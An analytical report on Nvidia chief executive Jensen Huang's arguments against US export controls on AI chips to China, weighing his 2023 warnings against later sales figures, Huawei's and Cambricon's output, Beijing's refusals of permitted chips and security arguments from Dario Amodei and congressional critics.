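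The Blackwell decision is the best test because Huang and the government disagreed. He wanted to sell the chips to China, but Combs (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington* that he had failed to persuade the administration. Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior advisers, including Rubio, by then Secretary of State, had argued against the sale. Huang told the Financial Times that week that "China is going to win the AI race", then issued a softer statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that it was vital for America to win, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025).

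Trade bargaining probably explains the timing of the H20 and H200 decisions better than lobbying does. Huang's influence is clearer in the administration's reasoning and the terms of the sales. Officials defended the sales with his argument that China should stay dependent on American technology, and Trump credited him with the lower 15% share. When Trump was looking for something to offer Beijing, he also had Huang, a prominent businessman, telling him that this concession would help the United States.

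### Huang before Congress in December 2026

In November 2026, during the 11 days between Huang's resignation as chief executive and his reinstatement, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China. On his return, he defended such sales again. In prepared remarks for the House on 1 December, quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he accepted that national security required some limits but wrote that "within those boundaries" America was stronger when its companies competed and won.

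He supported this with a comparison to mobile networks. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he wrote, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Restrictions could give Huawei, the Chinese company that became the largest supplier of 5G equipment, a protected home market in which to build scale and spread its technical standards for AI.

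The 5G comparison supports only part of his argument. Huawei did use a large home market to become a powerful exporter, and it could do so again with AI chips. But the United States fell behind in 5G because it had no major maker of network equipment whose sales to China it could have banned. In AI chips, it has the strongest supplier in the world. The 5G case is a reason to keep Nvidia competitive, but it does little to show that export controls would make Nvidia lose.

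Huang's argument did not answer the objection that selling chips to China would speed up Chinese AI whether or not it kept Chinese customers loyal to Nvidia. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, held this view, and EconoTimes contrasted Huang's remarks with a July 2026 statement in which Amodei opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Rubio had made much the same case against the A800 and H800 in 2023.

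Lawmakers had called Huang in partly over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of helping Chinese firms obtain restricted chips. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* that the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, and that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Investigators have not established that diversion took place, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As for Huang and Nvidia, an official at the Justice Department told Newsweek that it had nothing to show either had done anything wrong.

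Huang's case for licensed sales assumes that Washington can keep the best chips out of China while allowing lesser ones in, so it matters whether chips are being smuggled. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He later acknowledged under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny that it happened, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) recorded that he accepted the need for strong licensing rules. He still thought it would be good for America to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's index to the transcript. Both committees' summaries came from Republican chairmen who were openly critical of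 him.

In May 2023 Huang warned of harm to "American companies" and the new fabs, but by December 2026 he was describing the danger very differently. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, set out principles for American leadership in AI and hardly mentioned commercial harm. He wrote that the nation was "best served" when the world's AI infrastructure ran on American technology, and that "America's national security comes first". The change suited his audience. It also made his case harder to check, because anyone can compare a forecast of lost sales with company accounts, but there is no agreed measure of leadership in AI.

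Another of his principles was that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. A year earlier, Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have written a version of that first access into law. Huang now endorsed the priority but did not ask Congress to enforce it.

He also told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". His next sentence was about the methods that China and others might use to obtain restricted technology, which suggests he was conceding that he had underestimated the risk of espionage and smuggling. A broader reading is hard to believe, because the government had warned Nvidia about military use of its chips in August 2022 and Huang had been arguing in public about US policy towards China since May 2023. He did not withdraw his argument for selling to China, which Warren,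 the committee's senior Democrat, had already rejected in her opening remarks. She accused him of having spent years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

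## Has the damage Huang predicted come about?

Nvidia's quarterly sales have grown sixteenfold since Huang gave his warning, while its AI chip business in China has shrunk to almost nothing. Chinese companies make more AI chips of their own, as he predicted, but far too few to match Nvidia's output. The glut of fabs he warned of has not happened. It is hard to say how much of this the export controls caused, because the AI boom took off at almost the same time.

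### Nvidia's lost sales

Before BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, China and the other restricted destinations provided about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia put China's share at a mid-single-digit percentage for the quarter to January 2024. The share recovered once the H20 was on sale. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter to April 2025, all made before the licence order of 9 April. Kress said more than a year later, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), that H200 shipments to China had made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue. They rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter and then stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

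| Quarter ending | AI chip sales to China | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | no separate figure | about 25%, with other restricted destinations |
| January 2024 | no separate figure | mid-single digits |
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion (H20) | 12% |
| July 2026 | under $0.9 billion (H200) | under 1% |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion (H200 family) | 2% |
| January 2027, forecast | none | 0% |

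Nvidia's sales to China almost tripled under the controls at first, but their share of its total sales fell because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Its annual reports give total sales to China, gaming cards included, of $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023, $10.3 billion the next year and $17.1 billion the year after that. The heavy losses began with the H20 order in April 2025.

Nvidia warned investors that month to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The charge came to $4.5 billion because Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter, according to a transcript of its earnings call published by VectorShift, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Sales under the licences that Washington granted in August 2025 brought in only about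 $60 million.

These sums would have been a disaster for most companies. Yet on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress reported that revenue had still grown to $46.7 billion in the first full quarter after the order. Nvidia's annual sales rose from $27.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $60.9 billion, $130.5 billion and $215.9 billion over the next three years. For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, up 103% on a year earlier. It forecasts $130 billion for the next quarter, with no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

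Nvidia's growth does not prove that the controls were harmless, since the company might have grown faster without them. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion in May 2025. If Nvidia had won all of it on top of its other business, its sales for the year to January 2026 would have been 23% higher, a serious amount to lose.

But that sum assumes Nvidia could have made the extra chips. By August 2026 it could not meet the demand it already had. Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100% in the year to January 2028, but Nvidia expected only about 70% because of limited supply. While Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, losing the Chinese market mostly changes who gets them. She added that the H200 shipments were lowering Nvidia's profit margin, so the sales it has since given up were less profitable than its average sale. The damage was probably greatest in 2025, when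 Nvidia held stock designed for China that it could sell to almost nobody else.

### Other American companies

Nvidia's growth is weak evidence of how the rest of the industry has fared. AMD also had an AI chip for China, the MI308. In May 2025 the company estimated that the new licence requirement would cost it $1.5 billion of revenue that year, and it took a charge of about $800 million. Its 2025 sales still reached a record $34.6 billion, and the estimated loss equalled about 4% of that. In January 2026, eWeek's *Davos 2026* reported that AMD wanted approval to sell China the stronger MI325X.

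The controls made Lam Research, a Californian maker of chipmaking tools, more dependent on China for a time, the reverse of what Huang had feared. In October 2022 Lam, whose machines etch and coat silicon wafers, predicted that the new controls would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Judging by its annual reports, sales to China fell from about $5.3 billion in the year to June 2022 to $4.5 billion the next year. They then rose to $6.3 billion in the year to June 2024, when China accounted for 42% of Lam's revenue. Chinese chip factories that could not buy tools for advanced chips were buying more of them for older ones, some probably in case Washington tightened the rules again.

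Micron comes closest to being shut out of China in the way Huang described. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered from Beijing's 2023 ban. Micron has since benefited from a worldwide shortage of memory chips.

The controls have cost American companies billions of dollars, but the industry has not suffered the "enormous damage" Huang warned of. The condition he attached to that warning has not been met either, since US firms lost much of their Chinese sales in one valuable product line but kept selling many other products there.

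### How far have Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's?

Huang's account of the loss of the market is starker than the revenue figures. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share in China had dropped from 95% to 50% in four years. By October he was saying that it had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" and that Nvidia was "100% out of China", as Brussels Report quoted him. He has not published a method for these figures. The brokerage Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024, which fits a steep decline from a high starting point. The 0% figure can only have meant new sales of AI chips, because Chinese data centres were still using those they had already bought. It was no longer true by the summer of 2026.

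Chinese suppliers have not necessarily filled the gap in the market. Huawei's Ascend line is the main domestic alternative, and estimates of its output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026.

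Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Feith (2026), a former US national security official who supports the controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He said they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

Kress announced in August 2026 that Amazon's cloud business would install another two million Nvidia GPUs over about two years, or about one million a year. If each is five to eight times as powerful as a 910C, Amazon alone will add roughly eight to thirteen times as much computing power a year as Huawei's entire planned output of that chip. The comparison is rough, since Huawei sells other models and Feith was comparing each company's best chips, but it is hard to find an assumption that would close the gap.

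Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system, launched in 2025, links 384. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that it could outperform Nvidia's 72-GPU system of the time but would use about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so this is a reasonable solution for customers who can get the chips, but it doesn't help with a national shortage of them.

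### Did the controls create Nvidia's rivals?

The best evidence for Huang's warning is what Chinese companies bought. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, most of it for delivery in 2024. These companies knew about the Chinese alternatives and preferred Nvidia. Two months later, BIS barred the A800, the chip they had ordered. The import substitution that Huang had warned of can be seen in the later growth of Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips that had struggled for years to find customers. Its revenue rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to 2.9 billion yuan.

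But Cambricon's revenue for those six months was about $400 million, less than a tenth of Nvidia's H20 revenue in a single quarter in which sales were interrupted.

Critics of Huang's account reply that Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and that Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the controls. Some of the later growth also came from chips made outside China. CSIS reported in March 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than two million Ascend processors from TSMC, in breach of US rules.

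China's output of AI chips is now limited mostly by a lack of equipment and memory. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, lacks the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits. It can repeat steps on older machines, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data quickly. BIS banned sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers are still learning to make it.

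Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less, citing limited computing power as a main reason.

Much of the evidence cited by Huang and his critics is about different policies. Huang's evidence is about the ban on finished chips, which sent customers to Huawei and Cambricon. His critics' evidence is mostly about the limits on chipmaking tools and memory, which stopped those companies from serving all the customers they gained. Both effects can be real, since demand for Chinese AI chips rose and production did not keep up.

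The net effect of the controls can't be measured, because no one can observe how the same AI boom would have gone in China with free access to Nvidia's products. Cambricon would surely have grown anyway, since sales of AI chips rose almost everywhere. No one can say how much poorer Huawei would have been without the controls, because a separate US rule had cut it off from TSMC in 2020 and already given it strong reasons to build a domestic supply chain. The controls very likely sped up private Chinese companies' switch to domestic chips, but claims about how many years were gained or lost are guesses.

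### Beijing turns down permitted chips

In 2025, China began to refuse chips that the United States was willing to sell. In August, publicly owned computing centres were asked to buy more than half their chips from domestic producers, according to Brussels Report. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China.

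The H200 was treated similarly. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, said about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received around 10,000 each. The number in storage is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show at most $3.3 billion of H200 sales to China. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have received at most $5,500 for each, a small fraction of the normal price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sales to China or the estimate is too high.

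Kress gave no reason for the halt, which she announced as interim chief executive in November 2026. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that US officials had issued new export rules the day before. Both governments may therefore have had a part in the halt.

Huang's supporters can argue that the United States reopened the market too late. Beijing would not have dared to turn Nvidia away in 2023, they can say, but it could in 2025 because the controls had given Chinese suppliers two years of guaranteed customers and American policy had changed so often that no buyer could rely on it.

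The refusals also weaken his case. He has argued that China will stay dependent on American technology if American companies are free to sell it. A government that leaves H200s in a warehouse while its own AI companies are short of computing power is willing to sacrifice a lot to avoid that dependence. China would probably have tried to avoid it eventually under any US policy. If Beijing is limiting purchases, US export controls did not cause all of Nvidia's lost revenue since August 2025.

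Beijing has been willing to go without most American chips, which is a problem for supporters of the controls, who argue that China badly needs them. The small batches of H200s it let through suggest a compromise in which its leading developers get enough chips to keep working but Huawei keeps its customers.

### The fabs are full

In 2026 the industry was short of capacity, whereas Huang had predicted a glut. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028 and described "extreme pricing conditions in memory", which she attributed largely to AI construction. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The Semiconductor Industry Association put worldwide chip sales for 2025 at about $792 billion, already most of the way to the $1 trillion it had once thought possible by 2030.

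The factories that the CHIPS Act supports have had mixed results. TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024 and made its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there in October 2025. Micron broke ground on a large memory site in New York in January 2026. Intel has put off opening its first Ohio fab until 2030 or 2031, and Samsung delayed its plant in Texas, which was short of customers until Tesla signed a large contract in July 2025. Intel and Samsung lacked customers, as Huang had feared fabs would, but this was mainly because they had fallen behind TSMC and had little to do with export controls on AI chips.

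Events at Microchip Technology, which makes simple processors for cars and industrial machines, fit his prediction better. In December 2024 the company announced that it would close a fab in Arizona, and it paused its application for a CHIPS Act grant. Demand had slumped because its customers overstocked after the pandemic. China may make the next such slump worse, since the tools its fabs bought from Lam and others will add to the world's capacity for older chips. If so, the controls will have contributed to a glut, though not in a way that Huang mentioned.

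None of this is a fair test of Huang's warning about the controls, because orders from American cloud companies grew by far more than Chinese orders could have shrunk, which hid any effect of the controls. Without the controls, memory would presumably be even scarcer and the incentive to build fabs a little stronger, which is the direction Huang predicted. A collapse in AI spending would be a better test, because chipmakers would then need the missing Chinese orders, and some of the new American plants might stand half empty.

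### Are lost sales the right measure?

People who support the controls on security grounds do not judge them by Nvidia's revenue. Amodei set out this view in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for lasting military superiority or for repression. A model's power depends heavily on how much computing goes into it, and China can make only a limited number of chips. He concluded that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". If he is right, each sale Nvidia loses in China is a cost worth paying, and a table of lost sales shows the policy's cost but not its security benefit.

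The event that prompted Amodei's statement exposed a weak point in his argument. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei attributed such results partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thought it could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. On that view, the controls preserve a lead of months, and the value of so short a lead depends on how fast AI is improving.

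Amodei also has interests in the matter. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs many chips, which are in short supply. Fortune reported that Nvidia had dismissed some of Anthropic's stories about smuggling as "tall tales". But Anthropic also runs its models on Nvidia's hardware, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it, so quarrelling with Huang is somewhat risky.

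Huang replies that security itself depends on the world using American technology. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. He often says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. People in other countries who adopt these researchers' software have a reason to buy the chips it was written for, whether those come from Nvidia or from China's Huawei. This effect is plausible, and Kress named Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek among the models that already run on Nvidia's systems.

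It is less clear what the United States gains from this beyond the sales. Kimi's developers used American technology and still produced a model that alarmed Washington. A supplier can influence a dependent customer by threatening to cut it off, but Huang has opposed nearly every attempt to do that to China.
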